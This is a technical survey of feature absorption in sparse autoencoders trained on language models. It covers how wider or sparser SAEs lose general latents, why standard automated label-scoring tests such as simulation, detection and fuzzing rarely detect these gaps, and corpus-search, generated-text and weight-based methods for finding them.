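| Living things | Six levels, from 4 kingdoms to 43 genera | Names of 123,495 species in the GBIF taxonomy |

Each category's score was the F1, on half of the data, of the latent and firing threshold that had the best F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. General categories did not score worse as the SAEs gained latents for specific ones.

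The geographic result, however, provides little evidence about absorption. The researchers embedded the question "what country is [city] in" to test for countries and "what continent is [city] in" to test for continents, because no SAE reliably detected the continent without such a question. The "Asia" and "India" latents therefore received different inputs, so the test cannot show whether one fails to fire on an input where the other fires.

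The clearest evidence concerns spelling again. For the Gemini model, Peng and colleagues report how often the best latent for "starts with A" fires on words with particular beginnings:

| Words starting with | 512 latents | 2,048 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 96% | 24% | 95% |
| ah | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the SAE has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general "a" latent misses most of those words. It still fires on every "ah" word, for which the researchers list no separate latent. The decoder directions of the three specific latents also contain part of the direction for "a", which completes the pattern of absorption. At 131,072 latents, all four beginnings have their own latents, yet the general latent fires on almost all of the words. For several other letters, the share of words that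 the general latent fires on shows a similar fall and rise.

Peng and colleagues explain the sequence with an example of pets. An SAE with one latent available for pets learns a blurred "pet" latent that fires on every pet. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. On this account, Nabeshima's "female words" latent breaks up at the middle stage and should return in a much larger SAE with enough active latents, though the TinyStories experiments did not test this prediction.

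*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* questions whether parent and child are the right terms even for letters. In one of its TopK SAEs, the latent for S misses 682 test tokens, and a latent for "st" fires on them instead. Almost all the absorbing latents in the study sometimes fire without the parent's latent, and vice versa, so neither latent's set of tokens contains the other's. But absorption by definition makes a latent fire where the parent's does not, so it would produce this result even if the features themselves were perfectly nested.

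It also found that each absorbing latent took over only about 1% of the tokens that the parent's latent missed, so a label listing every exception would be very long.

### Does a wider SAE absorb more or less?

The return of the "A" latent cannot be attributed to width alone, because Peng and colleagues also raised the limit on active latents per input, from 32 in the SAEs with 512 and 2,048 latents to 128 in the largest. When they retrained smaller SAEs with 128 active latents, the dip disappeared, and they suggest that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. They ran this check at widths of 512, 4,096 and 32,768, but not at 2,048, where the table shows the gaps.

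This agrees with the earlier finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. It fits less well with the finding that wider SAEs also absorb more, since absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs kept rising as their width increased to a million latents. Peng and colleagues could reply that those SAEs had too few active latents for their inputs. They make this argument about Anthropic's large SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose sparsity penalty they consider too high.

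The argument may be right, but it makes the prediction hard to test. Nobody knows the true K for a language model, so any gaps that remain in a wide SAE can always be blamed on the wrong sparsity. An independent estimate of K would solve this problem, and Peng and colleagues agree that it is important to know when the sparsity is right.

Their measurements are also less strict than an absorption rate. They count a category as recovered if a latent's F1 score is above 0.6. A latent with perfect precision passes if its recall is above 43%, so a "recovered" parent could miss more than half of its inputs. Average F1 could also rise because there are fewer false alarms, while the gaps remain. The recall figures for "A" rule this out, at least for four word beginnings under that letter.

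Peng and colleagues' evidence that latents persist as SAEs grow also doesn't rule out absorption. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the toy models, absorption left the parent's decoder direction intact, so a latent could pass this test and still fail to fire on many of the inputs it should. They also compared activations, and 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents had matches with a correlation of at least 0.7. But if a rare latent always fires at the same strength, a copy that fires on only half of its inputs still has a correlation of about 0.7 with it (√0.5 ≈ 0.71).

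In the largest Gemini SAE, they found 114,762 pairs in which the parent's latent was usually active when the child's was, such as "Food" and "Potatoes", or "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". Absorption clearly does not affect every general latent. But the search required the parent to be active in at least about 70% of the child's cases, so it would have missed any pair with complete absorption, and the number of pairs does not show how common absorption is.

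The word test also used a different kind of input, giving the embedding model one word on its own. The first-letter experiments on Gemma used activations from the middle of a prompt, which also carry information about the surrounding text. A limit of 128 active latents is therefore probably less restrictive for a lone word than for a token in context.

Nor does the effect of width appear in every language model. In GPT-2 small, with an L0 of 120, Dalili and Mahdavi measured these mean absorption scores:

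| Design and test | 12,288 latents | 24,576 latents | 49,152 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, letters | 13.8% | 21.7% | 13.2% |
| BatchTopK, letters | 31.7% | 25.3% | 14.5% |
| TopK, families | 49.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| BatchTopK, families | 52.2% | 55.2% | 65.1% |

Only BatchTopK's family score rises steadily with width, and its letter score falls. At 24,576 latents, BatchTopK's mean family score also rose with L0, from 48.8% at an L0 of 60 to 65.9% at 240. This is unexpected, because allowing more active latents should make absorption less useful. Full absorption fell slightly over the same range, from 30.0% to 27.2%, so most of the increase in the family score must come from weaker main latents or from partial gaps.

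These results are consistent with both views. Wider SAEs may absorb more when the limit on active latents is tight, while the general latent may survive at any width when the limit is looser. A direct test would require training SAEs of several widths, each at several values of L0, on a language model's residual stream and measuring the parent's recall separately for each child. Peng and colleagues describe residual streams as a natural next step for their theory.

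## Why standard label scores miss the gaps

Nobody can check millions of labels by hand, so researchers use a language model to score them. The model reads a label and some texts, then predicts where the latent fires. The score can reveal only mistakes that affect the model's predictions on those texts. Standard tests seldom include inputs that fit the label but don't make the latent fire, such as "short" for latent 6510.

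### How the tests work

Simulation is the oldest of the common tests. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used it to score labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 reads a label and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on every token of ten texts. According to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, five of these texts contain some of the neuron's strongest activations and five come from the training corpus at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, over the tokens of all ten texts together:

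r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average over all tokens.

Researchers call this mixture top-and-random sampling. They include the strongest activations because neurons and latents fire rarely, which Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, describe as the main difficulty with purely random texts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that responds only to Socrates and Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A uniform random sample would probably mention neither, so it could not test the label.

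Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a binary classifier that separates texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. In their detection test, a scoring model is given a label and five shuffled texts at a time, and it marks each whole text 1 for activating or 0 for non-activating. To compare labelling methods, they scored every latent on 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. An earlier version of the test from EleutherAI used 50 activating texts and 20 random non-activating ones.

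Fuzzing works at the token level. The scoring model receives texts with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the label. In the EleutherAI version, all 70 texts contain activations. The marks fall on the activating tokens in 50 texts and on randomly chosen other tokens in 20. Each fuzzing run stored on Neuronpedia uses 20 activating texts and, for the wrong marks, five non-activating texts.

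SAEBench uses a small version of detection. For each latent, Karvonen and colleagues take the two texts with the strongest activations, two more sampled in proportion to activation strength, and ten random ones. GPT-4o mini predicts which of the 14 would activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score. If the latent doesn't activate on any of the ten random texts, a model that always answers "no" scores 71%.

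### Why skipped inputs stay out of the sample

The labels come from texts on which the latent fires, and the tests use more such texts plus random ones. A text on which the latent does not fire can therefore appear only among the random texts. Few random texts contain any particular concept, and fewer still contain a case of it that the latent skips.

Huang and colleagues made this argument about simulation. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If n% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is:

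1 − (1 − n%)⁵ ≈ 5n%

With n = 0.1, the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the label can get a perfect score even though half of what it describes is wrong.

The same calculation works for absorption. Suppose that a concept occurs in 1% of texts and that its latent skips a fifth of them. The latent then fires on 0.8% of all texts and skips 0.2%. Of the 99.2% of texts on which it is silent, the skipped ones make up 0.2/99.2, or about 0.2%. A test with 50 random non-activating texts has none of them with probability (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰, or about 90%. The other tests differ mainly in how many random texts they use:

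| Test | Random texts | Chance that none is a skipped text |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Bills and colleagues | 5 | 99% |
| SAEBench | 10 | 98% |
| Detection, EleutherAI | 20 | 96% |
| Detection, Paulo and colleagues | 100 | 82% |

A frequency of 1% is high, since Paulo and colleagues report that most latents fire on less than 0.1% of their data. If a concept appeared in 0.1% of texts and the latent skipped the same share of those texts, 99% of tests with 50 random texts would contain no skipped text.

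Finding a skipped text also has little effect on the score. In the version with 100 texts of each kind, one wrong answer costs half a percentage point. The next table assumes a scoring model that applies the label perfectly and a concept that occurs in 1% of texts:

| Share of matching texts skipped | Average detection score | F1 over all texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 99.9% | 0.89 |
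| 50% | 99.7% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.18 |

A latent that misses nine out of ten matching texts would still receive an almost perfect detection score. The last column shows what a test could find if someone knew the right answer for every text in the corpus. Even then, a latent that misses a fifth of the matching texts would have an F1 score of 0.89, high enough that most people would accept its label as good.

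Using more random texts would help but would cost more. In the 1% example, a 95% chance of including at least one skipped text requires about 1,500 random texts. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection with 100 texts costs $588 per 100,000 latents when Llama 70B does the scoring. At that rate, 1,500 texts would cost almost $9,000, and a concept ten times rarer would cost about ten times as much. Only a few of the added texts would be skipped ones, and most would be irrelevant.

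### Whether anyone would notice a lower score

Real scoring models make many mistakes of their own. In one experiment by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score was 0.74, and the middle half of the labels scored between 0.63 and 0.85. A drop of 0.001 from absorption would be too small to notice against that spread.

Scores also depend on which texts the test draws. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored the same latents on different random draws and measured how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between latents. Even for detection, the most stable of the four tests they compared, these differences accounted for only 18% of the variation in one language model and 7% in another. The ten latents with the highest scores on one draw had no reliable overlap with the top ten on the next. This instability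 is easy to overlook because average scores hardly changed between draws.

A label may get a high score even if the scoring model doesn't read it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined about 1,000 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for a GPT-2 small SAE. The software that built these runs had put an average of 3.6 marks on non-activating texts and 1.9 on activating ones. A rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts) of 0.969, while the language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. This rule requires the number of marks on the non-activating texts. A variant that doesn't use this number, fixed in advance, scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

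This does not prove that the language models used the shortcut. When Chen removed the difference in marks, the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only −0.001. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of SAEs are wrong.

Chen took 400 neurons from the data that Bills and colleagues released and predicted 1 on every token of the five top texts and 0 everywhere else. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. On top-and-random samples, then, much of the available score comes from telling the top texts apart from unrelated ones. The label "starts with S" does that as well as "starts with S, except 'short'", so the test doesn't favour the more accurate label.

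Bolik and colleagues compared prompts containing a noun with prompts that added an adjective, and looked for latents that fired on the first version but went silent on the more specific one. They scored the labels of up to 100 such latents per layer, along with those of latents that stayed active and randomly chosen latents. The latents that went silent tended to have the lowest average scores, but the tendency was weak. Some may have gone silent because of competition unrelated to a parent-child relationship, so the comparison does not isolate absorption. Still, the result suggests that ordinary label scores are a poor way to find latents with this kind of gap.

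### Cases in which a standard test could find the gap

The argument holds only if skipped texts are rare, and they are not rare for very common concepts. Suppose that 5% of words start with S, that a latent for these words skips a fifth of them, and that each test text has 25 words. If the words occur independently, the latent does not activate on 36% of texts (0.96²⁵), but only 28% of texts have no S word (0.95²⁵). Nearly a quarter of the non-activating texts would therefore contain a skipped word. A scoring model that spells reliably would label those texts as activating, and the detection score would drop by more than ten percentage points.

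First letters, the best-studied example of absorption, are therefore among the concepts for which detection is most likely to work, and few labels describe anything so common.

Skipped words can also appear within activating texts. A passage might contain "snake", on which the latent fires, and "short", on which it doesn't. Detection wouldn't reveal the gap, because the label correctly predicts that the latent fires somewhere in the passage. Simulation could reveal it, because it compares activations token by token. But if a sample had ten words on which the latent fires equally strongly and one that it skips, the activations predicted from a label covering all eleven would still have a correlation of about 0.95 with the real ones.

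In fuzzing, a wrong mark could land on "short", which fits the label even though the feature skips it. This would affect the score only if all the other marks in the text also happened to fit, because the instructions require every marked token to fit the label. If another mark falls on an unrelated word, the scoring model rejects the text, which counts as a correct answer.

In partial absorption, the latent fires weakly on "short", so the passage is an activating text and detection counts it as a success for the label. Sampling from every tenth of the activation range makes such passages more likely to appear, but they still count in the label's favor. Simulation suits this case better because it compares activation strengths. Predicting that the latent fires as strongly on "short" as on other S words would lower the correlation.

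### Choosing texts that resemble the activating ones

Paulo and colleagues note a problem with testing labels on random texts. If a latent fires on a word only in one context, a random non-activating text will probably not contain that word, so it cannot show whether the context matters. An obvious fix is to test on near misses instead.

Both they and EleutherAI suggest using latents with similar decoder directions to find harder texts. For a "starts with S" latent, the test would find these neighbours and collect texts on which they fire but the "starts with S" latent does not. If a neighbour has absorbed "short", its texts are the ones that the usual sample lacks.

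EleutherAI tried the method in 2024 but left the results in an appendix because the experiment did not fully account for latents that fire together. Paulo and colleagues recommended it but used random non-activating texts for their main results. *SAEBench* also uses random non-activating texts, as do van der Ben and colleagues in their detection test.

Similar texts should reveal some absorption, but the nearest latents may not be those that absorbed the concept. In the simplest toy case, the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so a search for neighbours would easily find the child latent. In the real example, the similarity with the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12 for latent 1085 and about 0.6 for latent 6510. If the two latents share only the probe direction, their similarity to each other is about 0.07, and a latent for another spelling pattern could easily be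 closer.

The gap may also be spread over many latents, like those in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that each took over only about 1% of the missed tokens. Texts from a few neighbours would then cover only a small part of the gap, but even a few skipped texts would be more than a random sample usually contains.

A lower score would also not determine what to do next. EleutherAI hopes to use neighbours to make labels more precise. For latent 6510, that could mean changing "starts with S" to "starts with S, except 'short'". The new label would score better but hide the absorption.

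### Metrics that penalize a broad label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework. Every method starts with two lists, one of how strongly a unit (a neuron, an SAE latent or a probe) fires on each input and one of whether the label applies to that input. A metric then converts the two lists into a score.

Their introductory example has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". With the neuron treated as a classifier for its label, three possible labels score as follows:

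| Label | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the label applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Precision cannot separate "pet" from "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal.

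Oikarinen and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and EleutherAI use "precision" and "recall" to judge the label, whereas the table above uses them to judge the unit, so their recall is the table's precision and vice versa. When EleutherAI says simulation is "biased toward recall", it means that simulation mostly rewards labels for covering all the activating texts, and hardly penalizes them for also covering texts that don't activate the latent.

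The researchers devised two tests that a reliable metric should pass. In the missing-labels test, they start with a correct label and delete about half of the inputs it covers, which makes it too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add random inputs until the label covers about twice as many, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both tests, and they required a drop of more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, on simulated units and on real ones from eight settings in vision and language.

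Absorption corresponds to the extra-labels test, because "starts with S" covers every input on which latent 6510 fires and others on which it does not. The figures below are the shares of real units for which the score fell as it should:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |
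| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Share of firing inputs that fit the label | 99% | 0% | Fails |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed, including cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Eleven failed, and the results for two were inconclusive.

The metrics failed mainly when units fired rarely. When a unit fired on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except the one in the last row could detect the extra labels. For a rare unit, most inputs neither activate the unit nor fit the label. These inputs dominate measures such as accuracy, so doubling a tiny number of positives hardly changes the result. This is a problem for SAE latents, which training pushes to fire rarely. Detection with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts estimates balanced accuracy, one of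 the metrics that failed.

Whether correlation passes depends on the sample. It passed when the researchers used all inputs, but failed when they used 25 inputs from the strongest 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. If a unit fires on 1% of inputs and the broad label covers another 1% where the unit doesn't fire, the 25 random inputs will include none of those extra cases 78% of the time. In those samples, the label's extra coverage doesn't affect the score.

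Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar result for units with known functions. They tested whether each metric scored correct unit-label pairs higher than incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 over all inputs, but 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

Replacing accuracy with F1 in an existing detection test would therefore not solve the problem. If the 100 random texts include no skipped input, applying the label perfectly still gives an F1 score of 1. The metrics that pass require a large, representative set of inputs, each marked for whether the label applies. Such data is available for first letters but rarely for anything more abstract.

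Passing the test also requires very little. The broad label in it is wrong about half of the inputs it covers, and a drop of 0.001 is enough. In the example where a latent skips a fifth of a concept found in 1% of texts, the scores over the whole corpus would be:

| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.999 |
| Accuracy | 0.998 |
| Correlation | 0.89 |
| F1 | 0.89 |
| IoU | 0.80 |

Correlation, F1 and IoU reflect the gap, but they don't show which inputs were skipped or whether the cause is absorption or an ordinary labelling mistake. The researchers describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

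### High-scoring labels with errors in both directions

The usual tests set a low standard, and this has visible consequences for neurons. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. These neurons were in the top 0.6% by score, and Bills and colleagues took a score above 0.8 to mean that a label accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations.

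For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers ran these sentences through GPT-2 XL to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the sentences by hand and judged over 95% valid. For labels about spelling, where GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes, they used a program instead.

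On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their labels, and only 50% of the inputs they fired on fit the labels. The mean F1 score was 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on a sentence about Thursday. A neuron labeled "color-related words" fired on violet and pink but not on magenta.

The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores. Every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any relationship harder to see. Even so, a high simulation score did not guarantee an accurate label.

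The experiment tested neurons, so absorption in an SAE cannot explain the misses. Many of the labels were wrong or incomplete, and Huang and colleagues question whether single neurons are the right units to label. The experiment is still relevant to latents because the researchers started with the label and looked for inputs that fit it, whether or not the neuron fired. With this method, half of the test texts in the "2000 and 2001" example would mention 2001, and the mistake would be hard to miss. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as a special case of the failure that such tests measure.

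## Tests that find inputs where a latent stays silent

If a latent's label is about a word's first letter, researchers can use a word list to find inputs that fit the label, whether or not the latent fires on them. For most other concepts, they ask a language model to search existing text for such inputs or to write new ones.

### Searching a corpus

Turner, Jermyn and Batson tried searching, in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), to find out how often a latent fires when its concept is present. They call this sensitivity, which is the latent's recall measured against its label.

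Earlier work at Anthropic had used simple programs to recognise concepts such as DNA sequences. No simple program can tell whether a passage is about neuroscience, so the researchers asked Claude to rate a concept's relevance to a passage from 0 to 10. They preferred searching for passages to writing them because Claude then only has to recognise the concept, whereas a writer would have to produce all the ways it occurs, in realistic proportions. Different versions of Claude gave similar ratings, and the researchers' own spot checks mostly agreed with them.

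Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of four concepts, which were the published descriptions of four latents in an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to test, which left brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. For each snippet, a latent passed if it fired on any of the 128 tokens.

Even by this lenient rule, the three latents were silent on most of the snippets that contained their concepts. The brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage Claude had rated 10, about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. The tourist attractions latent missed a passage about the history of Angkor Wat, rated 9.

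The researchers then checked every latent in the SAE against the snippets rated 9 or 10. The three original latents ranked in the top 0.1% to 10% by how many of the snippets they fired on. Other latents fired on more, but often tracked something else. The one that fired on the most brain sciences snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people. Only the tourist snippets had a latent that fired on all of them, and it responded to the history of tourist attractions.

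These misses are hard to interpret because the descriptions were loose. A latent labelled "brain sciences" may track something narrower, in which case the label is wrong. The researchers also found latents that filled some of the gaps, including one that fires near the word "brain", often where the original latent is silent. They suggest that several latents together represent a broad topic, but they could not account for every clear instance this way. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, and the researchers did not test whether absorption causes any of the gaps.

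Searching also takes a lot of reading when a concept is rare. If one snippet in 10,000 contains the concept, Claude has to read all 160,000 snippets to find about 16 examples.

### Writing texts that resemble the activating ones

Tian and colleagues avoid the search and also do without a label. Their test has three steps:

1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 excerpts on which the latent fires. Ten have the strongest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each excerpt contains the activating token and ten tokens on either side.
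2. Show the excerpts to GPT-4.1 mini with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts that share whatever the excerpts have in common.
3. Run ten of the new texts through the model and count how many activate the latent. This share is the latent's sensitivity.

Leaving the label out of the prompt rules out an overly broad label as the reason a new text fails to activate the latent. In early trials, adding a machine-written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

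The main experiment used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents and an L0 of 107, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 latents, of which 2,061 were suitable for the test. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 with a label score (SAEBench's detection accuracy) of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

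Ten texts give a rough estimate for any one latent. A latent that fires on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or lower about 3% of the time by chance, so a few of the 82 may have smaller gaps than their scores suggest. Chance cannot explain the 23, because a latent with that 80% rate would score 0.2 or lower less than once in 10,000 tests.

A more serious worry is that GPT-4.1 mini wrote poor imitations. To check, the researchers showed people several activating excerpts for a latent, along with one more text, and asked how closely it resembled them. The raters did not know where the extra text came from:

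| Source of the extra text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text that failed to activate the latent | 62 | 79% rated "indistinguishable" |
| Real activating excerpt | 24 | 83% rated "indistinguishable" |
| Text written for a different latent | 16 | All rated "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Raters marked only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated". The sample is small, and the raters included at least one of the researchers, but the blinding makes the result fairly convincing. All the latents in this check had label scores of at least 0.9, so it covers the cases where low sensitivity is most surprising.

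Some failures came from the way GPT-4.1 mini wrote the texts. In about 30% of the texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should have activated the latent, which gave the model little context. These texts failed to activate the latent more often than the others, although most still activated it. Eight latents had a label score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero, and short openings may explain three of those zeros.

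### Sensitivity in wider SAEs

Tian and colleagues also compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Sensitivity also fell as width increased in all seven SAE designs in the SAEBench collection, including Matryoshka SAEs.

The decline remained after the researchers reweighted the latents to give every SAE the same distribution of firing frequencies. They did this because wider SAEs contain more rare latents, which might have explained the decline.

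The averages cover only some of the latents. Each latent needed at least 15 activating excerpts in the 2 million tokens, and had to keep firing on at least 90% of those excerpts after the researchers shortened them. These rules excluded 51% of the sampled latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. The average for the widest SAEs therefore covers about one latent in five, and favours common latents that need little context. The decline also appeared with other cut-offs for the shortened excerpts, but the test cannot measure the sensitivity of the excluded latents.

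Absorption in Gemma Scope also increases with width and decreases with L0, so it could explain part of the pattern. The study does not separate absorption from other causes of low sensitivity. For example, a latent might respond to a detail that both GPT-4.1 mini and the human raters overlooked, or a concept might have split across several latents.

The test can also miss absorption. Suppose an "Asia" latent never fires on India. None of its 15 excerpts will have "India" as the activating word, and the instructions for GPT-4.1 mini rule out adding kinds of variation that the excerpts lack. The model could follow them without ever mentioning India, and the latent would then get a sensitivity of 1.

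Even a writer that covered the whole concept might miss a small gap. If a latent fails to activate on 5% of matching texts, ten new texts will all miss the gap about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it fails on 20%, they will all miss it about 11% of the time. This is still much better than a standard label test, in which 50 random texts had a 90% chance of missing a 20% gap in a concept found in 1% of texts.

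A more direct way to look for absorption is to take a text that activates the latent and make it more specific. Bolik and colleagues did something similar when they added adjectives to nouns and recorded which latents stopped activating. Texts that silence a latent are candidates for absorption, but they need a further check.

### Checking whether a gap is absorption

The method that Chanin and colleagues used for "short" can be applied to any single input that a latent skips. It consists of finding the latents that do fire, comparing their decoder directions with the concept's direction, and ablating the ones that contain it. The possible results point to different causes:

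| Result for the skipped input | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A probe finds little or no trace of the concept | The model barely represents the concept here |
| The concept's direction is present, but no active latent contains it | The SAE has failed to reconstruct it |
| An active latent has almost the same decoder direction as the silent one | Feature splitting |
| A more specific latent contains the direction, and removing that part changes the model's answer | Absorption |

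If no probe is available, the silent latent's decoder direction can be used as the concept's direction, because absorption left the parent's decoder direction intact in the toy models. This is less reliable in real SAEs, where hedging may have mixed other features into that direction.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* applies this kind of check to first letters. In one TopK SAE, the main latent for S missed 682 tokens. Other latents had absorbed 486 of these, and the "st" latent accounted for 306. The "st" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.476 with the "starts with S" probe.

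Such a high share was unusual. Across the study's 36 SAEs, only 19% of the tokens that the letters' latents missed were cases of absorption. The other 81% included many Indonesian verbs. Among verbs that the probe classified correctly, the latents for B missed 84 that start with "ber", of which one was absorbed, and the latents for M missed 243 that start with "me", of which six were absorbed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* attributes the remaining misses to the model's weak representation of these verbs' first letters.

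The total miss rate is a poor measure of absorption. Across the SAEs, the share of tokens that a letter's latent missed had a correlation of only 0.15 with the absorption rate. Counting only the misses where another latent associated with that letter fired raised the correlation to 0.95. A latent counted as associated with a letter if the letter was at least five times as common among the tokens that activated it as among all tokens. This narrower count needs a list of words but no probe or ablation, so it is an easy way to decide which gaps to examine more closely.

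Another useful test is to measure a silent latent's value before the SAE sets it to zero. In TopK SAEs with 20 active latents, this value was positive for the parent on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a child's latent fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The parent's encoder had partly detected the concept, but other latents had higher values, usually much higher in the less sparse SAEs. With at least 80 active latents, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so allowing a few more active latents would not have made it fire.

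Ablation is the hardest part of these tests to extend beyond spelling because it needs a suitable prompt and layer. For a concept such as deception, researchers may be able to show that another latent contains the concept's direction, but not that the model uses it there.

### Signs of absorption in the weights

Absorption changes the parent's encoder and the child's decoder, so an SAE's weights alone might be enough to detect it. Chanin and colleagues suggest this, but warn that a latent's encoder and decoder directions may differ for other reasons. *Broken Latents*, a post on the same toy model, describes this asymmetry as necessary for absorption.

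In the toy model, the parent's encoder direction is f₁ − δf₂ and its decoder direction is f₁. Their cosine similarity is:

1/√(1 + δ²)

The cosine similarity is 1 without absorption and falls to 0.71 when one child has fully absorbed the parent. If n children with perpendicular directions have each fully absorbed the parent, the encoder subtracts all of their directions and the similarity becomes 1/√(1 + n), which is 0.41 for five children.

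Similarities in real SAEs are typically well below 1. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average of about 0.8 in most layers of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, and about 0.55 in some early layers. The averages were much lower for a set of SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. A similarity of 0.71, the value for complete absorption in the toy model, would therefore be unremarkable in a real SAE.

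Zhang and Wang attribute the difference to the encoder's role as a gate. The encoder must keep the latent silent on most inputs, so its direction shifts away from that of a typical activation. The decoder only determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. This explanation applies to every sparse latent, whether or not its feature has children.

The child's latent, 1085, may provide even less evidence. Only about 1.4% of the squared length of its decoder direction lay along the "starts with S" probe. If that component were the only difference between its encoder and decoder directions, their cosine similarity would still be about 0.99.

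Comparing pairs of latents gives a more specific clue. In the toy model, the child's decoder direction overlaps with the parent's decoder direction but has no effect on the parent's encoder:

decoder with decoder: f₁·(f₂ + δf₁) = δ

encoder with decoder: (f₁ − δf₂)·(f₂ + δf₁) = δ − δ = 0

A search could look for pairs in which the first product is clearly positive and the second is close to zero. In a real SAE, the first product may be too small to distinguish from chance overlap. Latents 6510 and 1085 probably have a decoder similarity of about 0.07. Among 16,000 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, about six would be at least that similar to latent 6510, and real latents are likely to overlap more than random directions do. The search could produce a list of candidate pairs, but someone would still have to find inputs on which the child's latent fires and the parent's does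 not.

*Tree SAE* describes a test of related meaning that could shorten such a list. The test trains a probe to recognise the tokens that activate the child latent, then compares the probe's direction with the decoder directions of the parent and child latents. The lower of the two similarities is the pair's score. The child's activations serve as the training labels, so no one has to label tokens by hand. The paper combines this score with activation coverage, a condition that fully absorbed pairs fail, but the score could help identify those pairs if used without that condition.

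### Comparing two SAEs

Another way to avoid labelled data is to use a second SAE as the reference. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* analyses this approach using its idealised model of absorption, in which the general latent is intact in the first SAE and partly absorbed in the second.

The method weights each latent by its average squared activation, called its energy. It then assigns the energy of the first SAE's latents to those of the second so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, where two latents match well if they fire on the same inputs in similar proportions. The paper proves that the best assignment sends exactly the share of the general latent's energy lost through absorption, φ, to the absorbing latent and the remaining 1 − φ to the general latent's direct counterpart.

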